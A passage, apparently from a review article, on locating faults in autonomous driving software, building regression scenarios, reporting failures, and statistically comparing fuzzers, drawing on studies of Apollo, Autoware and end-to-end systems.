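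The symptom can also be much milder than a crash. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Apollo bug in which the ego vehicle stayed behind a nearly stationary car although it had room to overtake. The fault was in prediction, though an engineer would probably suspect the planner. A filter meant to discard predicted lane changes by nearby vehicles did not check whether a predicted path was a lane change, so it discarded valid paths too. Prediction then selected a wrong path that put the other car in the way, and given that path, waiting was a reasonable plan. Even an engineer who suspected prediction would have had to search more than 29,000 lines of code.

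Many errors have no consequences. For example, perception may lose a distant car for one frame, and the tracking software fills the gap. The earliest error in a recording therefore didn't necessarily cause the failure. A component that runs ten times a second also produces 600 to 1,200 outputs to check in a test of one to two minutes. Wan and colleagues report that an experienced member of their team commonly needs half a day or a whole day to understand one recording.

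### Bug studies and the state of debugging research

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 code changes in Apollo and Autoware and found 499 bugs in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, the best-known study of faults in driving software. They sorted the bugs into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 categories of affected components. Faulty algorithms and wrong configuration values accounted for a large share of the bugs, and other root causes included data errors and memory errors. Many bugs were in planning. Repairs of faulty algorithms were rarely simple and changed 104 lines of code on average.

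The mix of bugs depends on the software. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a similar study of openpilot, driver-assistance software that works with many ordinary cars. Of the 235 bugs in that study, 31% concerned the interface to particular car models and 26% concerned planning and control. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined Apollo and Autoware again and linked types of repair to 2,473 instances of symptoms. Fixes to data flow accounted for 364 of these (15%) and were linked to many different symptoms, so a symptom alone is a poor guide to the repair. All three studies count bugs that developers noticed and recorded, and do not show how often each kind causes a crash.

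Research on tracing failures to such bugs is scarce. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) found 15 papers published between January 2015 and February 2025. Two are bug studies, and the other 13 propose or test a method. The true number of papers is somewhat higher, because Shaw and colleagues manually screened only the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 search results and left out end-to-end systems. By comparison, the mapping of reality-gap research by Lambertenghi and colleagues covered 235 studies, though it used different selection rules.

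Debugging can be divided into four tasks: simplifying the scenario, locating the fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. For ordinary programs, engineers often locate a fault by comparing which lines of code run in passing and failing tests. This works badly for an autonomous driving system because nearly every module runs in every scenario, whatever the outcome. The software also rarely stops when an error occurs.

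### Replacing one component at a time

Wan and colleagues' program, DVCA, tests causes by asking what would have happened if one component had worked perfectly. The simulator already has most of the information this requires. It knows where everything is, which replaces perception and localization, and it knows the scripted paths of the other road users, which replace prediction. To replace control, it moves the ego vehicle exactly along the planned path. Planning has no such substitute, because nobody has a planner that always finds the best path. DVCA therefore works by elimination:

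1. It reruns the failing scenario with ideal substitutes for everything except planning. If the violation still occurs, it blames planning and reports the first planned path that breaks a driving rule.
2. Otherwise, it goes back to the real components and replaces one at a time, in the order perception, prediction, control, localization. It blames the first one whose replacement makes the violation disappear.
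3. It then searches for the last moment at which switching to the ideal substitute would still have prevented the violation. Each run halves the remaining period, so 1,200 outputs need about 11 runs.

Suppose perception never detects a pedestrian who sets off when the ego vehicle is 20 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. The vehicle needs 13.3 m to stop, so it stops in time if ideal detections begin at 14 m but not if they begin at 13 m. Perception produces ten outputs per second, or one per metre at this speed. DVCA reports the output at 14 m because it is the last one where ideal detections could begin and still prevent the collision, although perception had been failing since the pedestrian set off.

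The halving in step 3 works only if an earlier switch is always at least as good as a later one. This is not always true, because a vehicle that brakes can hit a pedestrian it would have passed safely without braking. Repeated runs also differ slightly, so DVCA matches moments by the ego vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, each rounded to a fixed step, rather than by exact output.

Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL. From 9,711 code contributions, they reconstructed six bugs that led to driving violations, and they added two from earlier research. DVCA identified the right component and a faulty output for all eight. It took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes for the planning bugs and 17.2 minutes for the only perception bug. But seven of the eight bugs were in planning, so always choosing planning would have identified the right component in seven cases.

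The researchers therefore also inserted artificial faults into the outputs of all five components. DVCA always identified the faulty component, and it identified the faulty output in every case except one of five control faults. The average time ranged from 2.7 minutes for planning to 20.3 minutes for control. These faults suit the method because they corrupt the same outputs that DVCA replaces.

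DVCA assumes that a single component is at fault. Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults rarely coincide because Waymo's vehicles drive up to 18,000 miles without a human taking over. That figure describes ordinary driving with mature software, whereas a fuzzer looks for unusual combinations in software with many known bugs. If faults in perception and control were each enough to cause the same collision, replacing either component alone would not prevent it, and DVCA would identify neither as the cause.

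Components can also share responsibility for a failure. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who sets off 14 m ahead, an extra 0.2 seconds of perception delay led to a crash. Ideal perception prevents the crash, so DVCA attributes it to perception. But if the planner had braked at 8 m/s², the car would have stopped in 13.25 m despite the delay. DVCA cannot detect this second remedy because it has no ideal planner to substitute. It also requires the other road users' future paths, which cannot be known in advance if they react to the ego vehicle during the run.

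### Changing the scene, then the settings

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for two things: the object that triggered the accident and the software setting that allowed it. Their program, ROCAS, searches for small changes that prevent the accident:

1. It replays the accident in a simulator.
2. Without touching the software, it changes the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians, lights or weather until the accident no longer happens. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest such change, favouring objects close to and in front of the ego vehicle.
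3. It compares the messages between modules in the accident run and the accident-free run, and finds the module whose output diverged first among those that led to the accident.
4. It restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The vehicle must drive almost as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the search could simply keep it parked.

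These are four of the published results:

| Accident | Change to the scene | Change to the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo treats a slow car as stationary and hits it | car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | speed limit for "stationary" from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
| Apollo stops although there is room between two stopped vehicles | one vehicle moved 5 cm | sideways safety margin from 0.6 to 0.2 m |
| LAV stops in a roundabout behind a red truck | truck removed | braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 |
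| LAV stops for a red light meant for another road | light set to green | braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 |

LAV is a modular research system that won a CARLA competition in 2021. One of its networks uses camera images to estimate the probability that the vehicle should brake. The red truck raised this estimate to about 0.2, above the threshold.

Step 3 needs a measure of how much two messages differ. ROCAS treats a message as a tree and averages the differences over its branches. If a planning message contains a lane number and four path points, and only two of the points have changed, the difference is $(0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$. As defined, the measure counts a one-millimetre shift as much as a one-metre shift. ROCAS therefore uses the first few seconds as a baseline for noise and looks for a sudden rise in the difference.

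The ROCAS study collected 184 accidents from earlier research and kept the 144 that were severe and could be triggered by something outside the vehicle. These fell into 12 types, and ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten of them. In one of the other two, vehicles hit the stationary ego vehicle from the side or behind. In the other, LAV had no route to its destination and drove into a kerb or vegetation. Both systems lacked a feature for these situations, so there was no setting to find. Three of the types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the success rate is based on less variety than the total suggests.

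Apollo has 1,114 settings, and even after step 3 reduced the number to search, the search took 76% of ROCAS's running time. Without step 3, a search through all modules found no responsible setting within 12 hours. Feng and colleagues report that step 3 removes 85.8% of the settings on average, but that average weights Apollo's four main modules equally. Most of the Apollo accidents involved planning, which has the most settings, so the reduction for a typical accident is closer to 81%.

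Changing a setting may prevent one accident without repairing the underlying fault. With the new limit of 0.5 m/s, Apollo would still treat a car moving at 0.4 m/s as stationary. A braking threshold of 0.9 might lead LAV to ignore real red lights. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the vehicles completed more journeys than before. This does not rule out new dangers, and all the runs were fairly similar to the accidents. Feng and colleagues describe ROCAS as a way to tune settings, not to fix them.

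DVCA helped to trace what appears to be the same fault as the one with the two stopped vehicles. After it had identified a faulty planning output, Wan and colleagues compared the code behind that output with the code behind a harmless one. They ranked each line by

$$\frac{f}{f + p}$$

where $f$ measures how much the line contributes to the failing execution and $p$ how much it contributes to the passing one. A line that runs only in the failing execution scores 1. (The paper prints one minus this fraction, which would rank these lines last.) This narrowed the search from 400,000 lines to 53. The comparison of executed code, which fails for a whole run, thus became useful once DVCA had isolated one output. The cause was the same safety margin that ROCAS identified, but Wan and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the margin never adapts to the situation. Lowering it to 0.2 m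 would leave that fault in place.

### From the module to the code

HINT, the program by Zheng and colleagues, tries to reach the faulty code without any new simulation. Agents based on a language model first examine the recording, form hypotheses about which module failed, and check each one against the module's inputs and the vehicle's later behaviour. They then work through the steps of the suspected module. One agent reads the design documents and writes down what a step should do, while another reads only the code and writes down what it does. HINT scores each step by the mismatch:

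$$S = p_0 + (V - p_0)\,R_g\,R_c$$

$V$ is the size of the mismatch, $R_g$ measures how well the documents support the description of the intended behaviour, and $R_c$ is the share of the relevant code that the agent managed to analyse. With $N$ steps to choose from, $p_0 = 1/N$. For ten steps, a mismatch of 0.8, $R_g = 0.9$ and $R_c = 0.8$, the score is $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.72 = 0.60$. If the documents are poor and $R_g$ is 0.3, the score falls to 0.27. HINT discards steps that score below 0.3, so it can miss an obvious fault in poorly documented code.

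The researchers tested HINT on Apollo 9.0 in CARLA with 63 artificial faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. They kept a case only if the corrected version passed the scenario and the faulty one failed. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. It ranked the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) among its top five suggestions for seven of them and first for two.

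When the researchers supplied the correct module, HINT ranked the right class first in five cases, while Claude Code, a general programming agent based on the same language model, did so in one. On the artificial faults, however, Claude Code ranked the right class first in 57% of cases and HINT in 46%. These faults covered prediction, planning and control but not perception, and each led to a failure within five seconds.

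### Diagnosis from a recording alone

DVCA and ROCAS need a scenario they can rerun, which engineers often don't have after an incident with a real vehicle. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes investigations of Volvo's driverless mining trucks, which often start with a recording of several gigabytes and a short written report. The time given in the report may be several minutes late, and the person who filed it may have suggested a cause, which can mislead the analysis.

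Their method removes the suggested cause from the report and gives it to only one language-model agent, which looks for evidence for and against it. Conventional programs find the moment of failure and extract the relevant signals, which another agent condenses into a timeline. Several agents then analyse the timeline separately, using different techniques. One builds a tree of possible causes, and another traces the code that produced each message. Every agent must also look for evidence against its own explanation. The method merges matching explanations and ranks an explanation higher if several agents reached it independently.

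Seegers and colleagues tested it on 12 past incidents, using the code as it stood just before each repair. They compared it with a single agent that had the same language model and tools. Each method could propose three explanations per incident:

| | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with the faulty module named | 11 | 9 |
| Incidents with the faulty file named | 10 | 8 |
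| Incidents with the faulty function named | 6 | 4 |
| Median cost per incident | US$8.69 | US$0.94 |

In one incident, a truck that was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp sometimes drove onto it. The software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the truck didn't detect the edge. The report blamed the speed control, and the single agent followed the report in all three of its explanations and missed the real fault. An agent that had not seen the suggested cause found the fault, but the method ranked its explanation third because no other agent had reached it. In another incident, only the agent that knew the suggested cause found an explanation that both experts rated fully correct, so ignoring the suggestion would have been a mistake.

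The advantage of two incidents is small, and the multi-agent method cost about nine times as much. The experiment did not test whether nine runs of the single agent would have done equally well. The explanations were also difficult to judge. One of two Volvo engineers accepted at least one explanation in nine incidents, the other in only four. In three incidents, the method named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. Unlike DVCA, the multi-agent method does not test whether removing the suspected cause prevents the failure. Where engineers can rebuild the incident in a simulator, such a test would be the natural next step.

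### Systems without separate modules

An end-to-end network has no message between perception and planning that a tester could replace. Feng and colleagues state that ROCAS can find only the triggering object in such a system. Knowing the object still helps engineers. If the vehicle brakes for a red truck but not for a blue one in the same place, they know what kind of images to examine and collect. Many of these systems also keep some conventional parts. In TransFuser++, for example, a tester could replace the controllers with ideal ones to find out whether the network or the control was at fault.

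*CorrectAD* (2025) uses a model to assess whether a collision was due to the foreground, the background or the weather, based on video from six viewpoints and the planned path. The model outputs yes or no with a confidence score. This output is inferred from a recording and doesn't establish the cause. In a simulator, a tester can check whether the weather was responsible by rerunning the scenario in clear weather.

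The fault may also lie in the training data. In October 2020, openpilot users complained that it crossed the inner lane line in long bends at night. The developers found errors in the program that calculated the car's true motion for the training data. In these bends, the program had tracked patches of headlight on the lane lines as if they were fixed points on the road, although the patches moved with the car. The network had accurately learned the resulting errors from the data, so searching the driving software alone would not have found the cause.

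### Regression scenarios that keep the mechanism

After engineers fix a fault, they need tests that show whether it returns in a later version. They can rerun the original failing scenario, but a version with the same fault may pass it just because the vehicle arrives half a second later. A set of variants of that scenario is harder to pass by luck, provided they all trigger the same fault.

*Bug2Scenario* describes a program that creates such variants from failures found by DriveFuzz. A language model first summarises the failure as a pattern that records who was involved, how they interacted, what the oracle reported and which conditions must stay the same. For a collision, the pattern might state that a vehicle blocks the ego vehicle's route and the ADS does not slow down. The model then proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that preserve these conditions.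 Fixed rules turn the proposals into exact coordinates, and Autoware drives the resulting scenarios in CARLA. People watch the videos and examine the recorded data to decide whether the mechanism is still the same.

Of 1,000 DriveFuzz runs, 169 failed, and a manual audit found 13 in which the recorded combination of failure types was wrong. The auditors marked 19 as uncertain. Red-light violations occurred in 150 of the 169 failures, so two failures picked at random would both include one 79% of the time. A second red-light violation is therefore very weak evidence that the same fault has recurred.

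In the main experiment, six language models each proposed one variant for each of 30 failures, for a total of 180 variants. For comparison, the same models proposed another 180 from only a summary of the scenario and the failure type.

| Result | With the pattern | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|
| An oracle reported a failure | 94 | 87 |
| The failure seemed compatible with the original in an automatic check | 84 | 72 |
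| Reviewers confirmed the same mechanism | 65 | 53 |
| Reviewers confirmed it fully or partly | 99 | 80 |

Counting every reported failure as the same bug would give 94 instead of 65 for the first method, an overcount of 45%, and 87 instead of 53 for the second, an overcount of 64%. The automatic check removes some of the excess, but at least 19 of the variants it accepted from each method did not clearly preserve the mechanism. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle on the ego vehicle's route, but the variant from plain prompting produced a red-light violation, so testing with it would not show whether a repair for the collision worked.

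The evidence that the pattern helps is weaker. If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as 65 against 53 would occur about one time in ten ($p = 0.104$). For full or partial preservation, the difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.011$). Both tests treat the 180 pairs as independent, but each original failure appears six times, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Partial preservation is also less useful for regression testing, because at least five of the 99 variants triggered no oracle and would pass even with the fault still present.

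Failures with several symptoms were much harder to reproduce. With the pattern, reviewers confirmed the mechanism in 63% of variants if the original failure had one symptom, 25% if it had two, and 6% if it had three. For nine failures without any confirmed variant, the researchers gave a language model the earlier results and asked it to try again. In four more rounds and 132 variants, it succeeded for three of the nine, all in the first two of these rounds. The researchers didn't compare this with making more attempts without feedback, so the feedback may not explain the three successes.

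The pattern describes what happened on the road but doesn't identify the faulty code. Two different faults can produce the same pattern. For example, the ADS may fail to slow down in one version because perception fails to detect the blocking vehicle, and in the next because planning miscalculates that vehicle's speed. To tell these faults apart, a regression test would also need to check the output of the module that engineers originally found at fault.

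The regression test also needs enough runs, because a flaky failure can pass once by chance. If all variants fail equally often, running nine of them once each provides as much evidence as running one nine times, and it covers more situations. In each run, the test should confirm that the dangerous situation arose. If a car pulls out at a fixed time and the new version of the ADS reaches the junction two seconds later than the old version did, the run passes without testing the repair. Starting the car when the ego vehicle comes within a set distance avoids this.

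## What failure reports should contain and what failure counts mean

Engineers can turn a failure into a regression test only if its report lets them run it again. Suppose a paper states that a fuzzer made Apollo hit a pedestrian. A reader who wants to repeat or question the finding needs these items:

| Item | What to record | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | version, changed settings, bypassed modules | one threshold decided whether Apollo hit a slow car in the ROCAS study |
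| Simulator | version, timing mode, time step, computer load | late images delay braking |
| Map and scenario file | routes, starting states and triggers in a form a program can run | one Autoware collision required an obstacle within a particular 66 cm |
| Random seeds | seeds for traffic, sensors and the search | other traffic can turn a failure into a pass |
| Oracle | every rule with its threshold | 33 of DoppelTest's failures depended on which speed counts as stopped |
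| Repeats | number of failures and number of runs | a repair can seem to work on a scenario that fails 3 times in 10 |
| Logs | sensor data, messages between modules, commands, positions | only the commands showed that CARLA had ignored Autoware's steering |
| Attribution | the cause, whether the ADS could have avoided the failure, and who decided | Lu and colleagues blamed Apollo for only 15% of AV-Fuzzer's violations |

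### Three fuzzers checked against the list

*DriveFuzz* covers oracles, logs and the causes of failures well. The paper gives a threshold for each oracle and each part of the fitness score. The fuzzer saves the failing scenario and records all messages between the parts of the ADS, so that engineers can replay them. Testing a repair also requires the scenario file, because a recording doesn't respond to new commands.

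Of the 34 bugs, 33 were new. For each new bug, the paper lists the faulty component, the resulting kinds of failure and the root cause, but not how often a scenario with that bug fails. Kim and colleagues reported all the bugs to the developers, who had confirmed ten by publication, eight in Autoware and two in CARLA. The 13 bugs in Behavior Agent were still awaiting confirmation, so most of the diagnoses rest on the researchers' own analysis.

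Naziri and Stocco report which systems Foresee tested and how many routes and repetitions it used. But the saved state apparently leaves out speeds, and some collisions are hard to attribute to the tested system because a neighbouring car swerved into the ego vehicle. The totals therefore count the collisions the method produces, not faults in InterFuser or TransFuser.

DynNPC does best on attribution, although Lu and colleagues describe a manual check only for the violations that their diagnosis tool attributed to Apollo. They also give the exact versions of Apollo and LGSVL and the number of searches per fuzzer.

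Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) did not use a fuzzer, but their paper, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, shows how much more a report can include. They published their simulator set-up, maps and configured driving systems with instructions for repeating the experiments. They also reported that, to make runs repeatable, they fixed the random seed of CARLA's built-in driver, switched off multithreading in Apollo and forced Autoware's modules to run in a set order. They note that the fixed order restricts Autoware to one of its possible behaviours.

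### Comparing fuzzers over repeated campaigns

A campaign is one complete search with a fixed budget. Mutations are random, so two campaigns with the same fuzzer give different results, and a fair comparison needs several campaigns per fuzzer. Each campaign should contribute one number, such as how many kinds of failure it found. Individual failures should not be used as data points because many descend from the same parent scenario.

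Suppose fuzzer X finds 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20 kinds of failure in five campaigns, and fuzzer Y finds 9, 10, 11, 13 and 16. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann-Whitney test, ranks all ten results from lowest to highest. X gets ranks 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which sum to 36. If the fuzzers were equally good, the expected sum would be 27.5. There are 252 ways to give five of the ten ranks to X, and 24 of them produce a sum at least as far from 27.5 as 36 is, so $p = 24/252 \approx 0.095$. The difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

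The test measures how surprising the difference is, not how large. For the size, researchers often use the Vargha-Delaney effect size, which compares every campaign of X with every campaign of Y:

$$A = \frac{\#(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(X = Y)}{m\,n}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of campaigns, and # denotes the number of pairs. X wins 21 of the 25 pairs, so $A = 0.84$. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and by convention 0.71 or more means a large difference. Cliff's delta, which Humeniuk and colleagues cite, equals $2A - 1$, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.68 here. The effect in this example is large but the evidence is weak, so more campaigns are needed.

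Some published comparisons ran too few campaigns to reach statistical significance. With three campaigns per fuzzer, the smallest possible two-sided $p$ is 0.1, even if every campaign of one fuzzer beats every campaign of the other. With two, it is 0.33. Chen and colleagues ran their two-stage method three times, and Tang and colleagues ran Causal-Fuzzer twice in each traffic situation. Reaching $p < 0.05$ requires at least four campaigns per fuzzer, and with five the smallest possible $p$ is 0.008.

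In its lane-change test, SimFusion beat the surrogate-assisted search in 19 of 36 pairs and tied in two. This gives $A = 0.56$ and a $p$ of about 0.8, so SimFusion's higher average could easily be due to chance.

A significance test also doesn't correct for an unfair comparison. MORLOT's original advantage over random testing was statistically significant, but it came from how the program counted collisions.

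### Why results from different papers rarely compare

AV-Fuzzer's results vary widely between studies. It found an average of 246 violations in 12 hours with Apollo 8.0 in LGSVL, three violations in six hours with InterFuser in CARLA, and one near miss in 40 runs with Apollo 5.0. The studies used different ADSs, simulators, test budgets and definitions of a separate violation, so no single figure represents AV-Fuzzer's performance in general.

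The definition of "crash" varies between studies. In its CARLA tests, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) counts a run as a crash if the vehicle collides or fails to reach its destination within 200 simulation steps. A car that waits too long behind a stopped lorry therefore counts as a crash. DriveFuzz would report a failure only after the car had stood still for 60 seconds, and would classify it as immobility.

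Excluding accidents caused by other vehicles can also change how tools compare. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites manual analyses in which other vehicles caused 151 of 192 accidents from AV-Fuzzer and 10 of 31 from DriveFuzz. Excluding these leaves 41 and 21 accidents, which reduces the difference between the tools from a factor of about six to about two. Near-duplicates also inflate counts. In another experiment, 52 of the 330 scenarios that DoppelTest generated ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle's driving.

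Drivora, which Cheng and colleagues presented in January 2026, removes some of these differences. It runs five published testing methods on CARLA and stores every scenario in one format, Drivora's own template, which shares the name OpenScenario with the industry standard. The template lists the route and start time of each vehicle and pedestrian, the obstacles, the part of the map, the weather and the duration of each traffic-light phase. Drivora executes each run in an isolated container and automatically saves the logs, configuration and observed states, which covers several items on the list above.

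The template gives pedestrians a fixed start time, but the pedestrian in the earlier examples starts moving when the ego vehicle comes within a certain distance. If a new version of the ADS drives more slowly, a pedestrian with a fixed start time may have crossed before the ego vehicle arrives. The template's list of planned routes also doesn't fit fuzzers that choose other vehicles' movements during the run, as DynNPC does. Users can extend the template, but they then have to check that the other methods still work with it.

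Even with a common platform, testers must still choose the oracle and define what counts as a duplicate. Because each ADS runs in the CARLA version it was made for, Drivora is better suited to comparing fuzzers on one ADS than to ranking the ADSs. Cheng and colleagues showed only example failures and speed measurements, and had not yet compared the methods systematically.

### A failure count is not a crash rate

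A fuzzer tests dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic. Suppose risky cut-ins make up 50% of the tests but only 1% of driving situations, and the ADS fails in 40% of cut-ins. They then add $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20$ percentage points to the failure rate in the tests, but only $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ points on the road.

Importance weighting corrects for this. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ on the road, $q(x)$ the probability that the test program chooses it, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate on the road is

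$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A cut-in gets the weight $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and an ordinary situation gets $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. Suppose 1,000 tests contain 500 cut-ins with 200 failures and 500 ordinary situations with one failure. The raw failure rate is 20.1%, while the weighted estimate is $(200 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1.98)/1000 \approx 0.6\%$. The one ordinary failure contributes a third of the weighted estimate. If there had been two ordinary failures by chance, the estimate would have been 0.8%. Concentrating tests on dangerous scenarios can thus leave the road failure rate highly uncertain.

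The method requires $p$, which must come from traffic data. If cut-ins are actually 2% of driving, their contribution doubles. It also requires $q$, which is unknown for a genetic algorithm because each choice depends on earlier results. Every situation in which the ADS might fail must have some chance of being selected, because no weight can correct for a scenario that the program never tries. Finally, the cut-ins in the tests must resemble those on the road. A fuzzer that has learned to make cut-ins as tight as possible will find a higher failure rate than ordinary cut-ins would produce.

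Even a correct $\hat r$ is a rate per situation. To convert it to crashes per kilometre, the tester has to know how many such situations occur per kilometre. The simulator also has to predict real outcomes, which is a separate problem.

Li and colleagues also describe subset simulation, which splits a rare event into steps that are less rare. Suppose one run in ten brings the ego vehicle within 2 m of another road user, one in ten of those brings it within 0.5 m, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The collision probability is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. A thousand random runs would produce about one collision, but 300 runs at each of the three steps would produce about 30 successes per step, which is enough for a rough estimate. The starting runs still have to follow the distribution of real traffic.

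Public benchmarks have the same weakness as raw fuzzing counts. The CARLA Leaderboard scores driving systems on route completion, with deductions for infractions. The tested system was not at fault in 25 of 104 Leaderboard accidents, according to an analysis cited by Li and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) concludes that the Leaderboard cannot distinguish failures the vehicle could have avoided from those it could not.

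### Deriving hard scenarios instead of searching for them

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, and his colleagues argue that testers should calculate which scenarios are hard but manageable and test those, because a count of randomly found failures doesn't show what the driving system can handle or what the tests have covered.

Passed tests can also mislead. Suppose the ego vehicle merges onto a road where another car has priority. Both drive at 10 m/s, and they can collide only if both are within 5 m of the merging point at the same time. If the ego vehicle starts 50 m from that point and the other car starts 65 m from it, they will not collide even if the ADS ignores the other car. Li and colleagues would discard this test because the ego vehicle could pass it without changing speed.

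Their method divides driving into simple conflicts, each with an ego vehicle, a car arriving with priority and a stationary vehicle beyond the conflict point. The ego vehicle can either wait or go, and going is safe under two conditions:

- It must clear the crossing before the arriving car gets there, even if that car drives at the speed limit.
- It must then be able to stop behind the stationary vehicle.

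In experiments by Li and colleagues (2024), the crossing at a yield sign was 24 m long and the speed limit was 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. According to their acceleration figures, Apollo needs about 5.4 seconds to cover 24 m from a standstill. The arriving car must therefore be at least $5.4 \times 22.2 \approx 120$ m away for Apollo to cross safely. Apollo leaves the crossing at about 9 m/s and then needs roughly 15 m to stop. The hardest fair test places the arriving car 120 m away and the stationary vehicle 15 m past the crossing. If the arriving car is any closer, Apollo should wait.

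A well-designed ADS that goes safely in this test should also manage when both distances are longer. Li and colleagues call this property rationality. If it holds, a few tests along the boundary cover all the easier ones. They varied both distances up to 320 m, first in steps of 40 m and then more finely wherever the ADS switched between waiting and going. The tests covered Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0 and the built-in drivers of CARLA 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3:

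| Situation | Tests | Tests with defects | Share | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% | 221 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% | 0 |
| Lane change | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% | 403 |
| Merging at a yield sign | 4,687 | 781 | 17% | 781 |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% | 1,405 |

Defects also include traffic violations, blocked roads and software crashes. Apollo's software crashed 667 times during lane changes. Most accidents occurred near the boundary, when the ADS overestimated how quickly it could get across.

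Like a fuzzer's total, the 27% is not a crash rate, because the tests are concentrated where the behaviour changes. The shares also depend on what counts as a defect. Autoware had none in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes, but Li and colleagues' 2025 paper lists the same behaviour as a failure to make progress. In 948 of the 1,405 accidents, the arriving car hit the ego vehicle. Under the oracle in the 2024 experiments, the vehicle that hits the other with its front is at fault, but the totals include accidents where either vehicle hit the other. Counting accidents where the ego vehicle was hit is reasonable when it had pulled out in front of a car with priority, but it shows that using calculated scenarios doesn't by itself settle which vehicle is at fault.

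They also do not guarantee realism. LGSVL's built-in driver could stop from 20 m/s within 5 m, an average deceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravitational acceleration. Li and colleagues acknowledge that results for such a vehicle have limited value. The Apollo, Autoware and CARLA tests also took the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so they could not reveal perception faults.

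The 2025 results cover these four systems and four end-to-end ones (InterFuser, TransFuser, MILE and LMDrive). The results undermine the shortcut the method depends on, because all four end-to-end systems and Apollo sometimes failed an easier test after passing a harder one. In the situations where this happened, it occurred in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. LMDrive, which uses a language model, merged safely in front of a car 35 m away. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

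Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be rational. Until they do, passing the hardest calculated test is weak evidence that a system will pass easier ones, so testers have to search those too. This is the best argument for fuzzing, which doesn't depend on the ADS behaving consistently or on a model of how the vehicle brakes.

Fuzzers can also find failures in situations that nobody thought to calculate. A list of priority conflicts would not have included the steep slope where Autoware mistook the road for an obstacle, or the puddle that made Behavior Agent's car shoot off. *DriveFuzz* deliberately allows unusual but possible events, such as a person on a highway. Li and colleagues' tests assume that everyone else obeys the traffic rules and that there are no construction sites. These assumptions prevent unfair verdicts, but real drivers run stop signs,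 and an ADS should brake for them when it has room.

Calculated tests are better for known conflicts, where they can show that a safe response existed. Fuzzing suits the remaining situations, provided that someone checks who caused each failure.

### What practitioners ask for

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at one car manufacturer for their views on such research. A small group proposed 12 open questions, and five people rated them from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 each, were how an end-to-end design changes testing and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The credibility of simulators followed at 4.2.

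The researchers then looked for papers on the two top questions and selected 17. Sixteen proposed ways to generate critical scenarios and only one dealt with completeness, so the company has many published methods for finding more failures but very little guidance on when it has tested enough.

The practitioners considered AutoFuzz promising but could not easily adopt it, because many of their scenarios are recordings that a program cannot freely change. They rated CCTest, the method from Sifakis's group, as highly valuable, because differences between versions of a system show most clearly near the limit of what it can handle. The company already used techniques similar to subset simulation, but the large number of variables in a scenario remained a problem. MORLOT's scenarios seemed hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. The practitioners also asked for a common framework for comparing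 methods, which Drivora tries to provide. These opinions come from one company, and the participants based them on summaries in a workshop.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people, 59 of them from research institutes. They derived seven needs from the answers. Four concern driving systems in general:

| Need | Share of follow-up responses |
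|---|---|
| More varied rare situations | 59% |
| A smaller gap between simulation and reality | 51% |
| More comprehensive test criteria | 30% |
| Better defences against attacks | 26% |

The other three concern communication between vehicles of different makes, the quality of test cases written by language models, and models that combine text with sensor data. The percentages fit 73 responses, but the paper reports 27 follow-up participants, so they are a rough guide to priorities.

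One practitioner warned that "a good metric does not equal a good driving performance". An ADS can achieve a low collision rate by constantly braking hard, which annoys passengers and risks collisions from behind. Another practitioner complained that when the whole system is tested, the outcome is easy to see but the part that went wrong is hard to find. Reports that include logs and attribution along with a count would help with both problems.

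### Voluntary reports and compulsory ones

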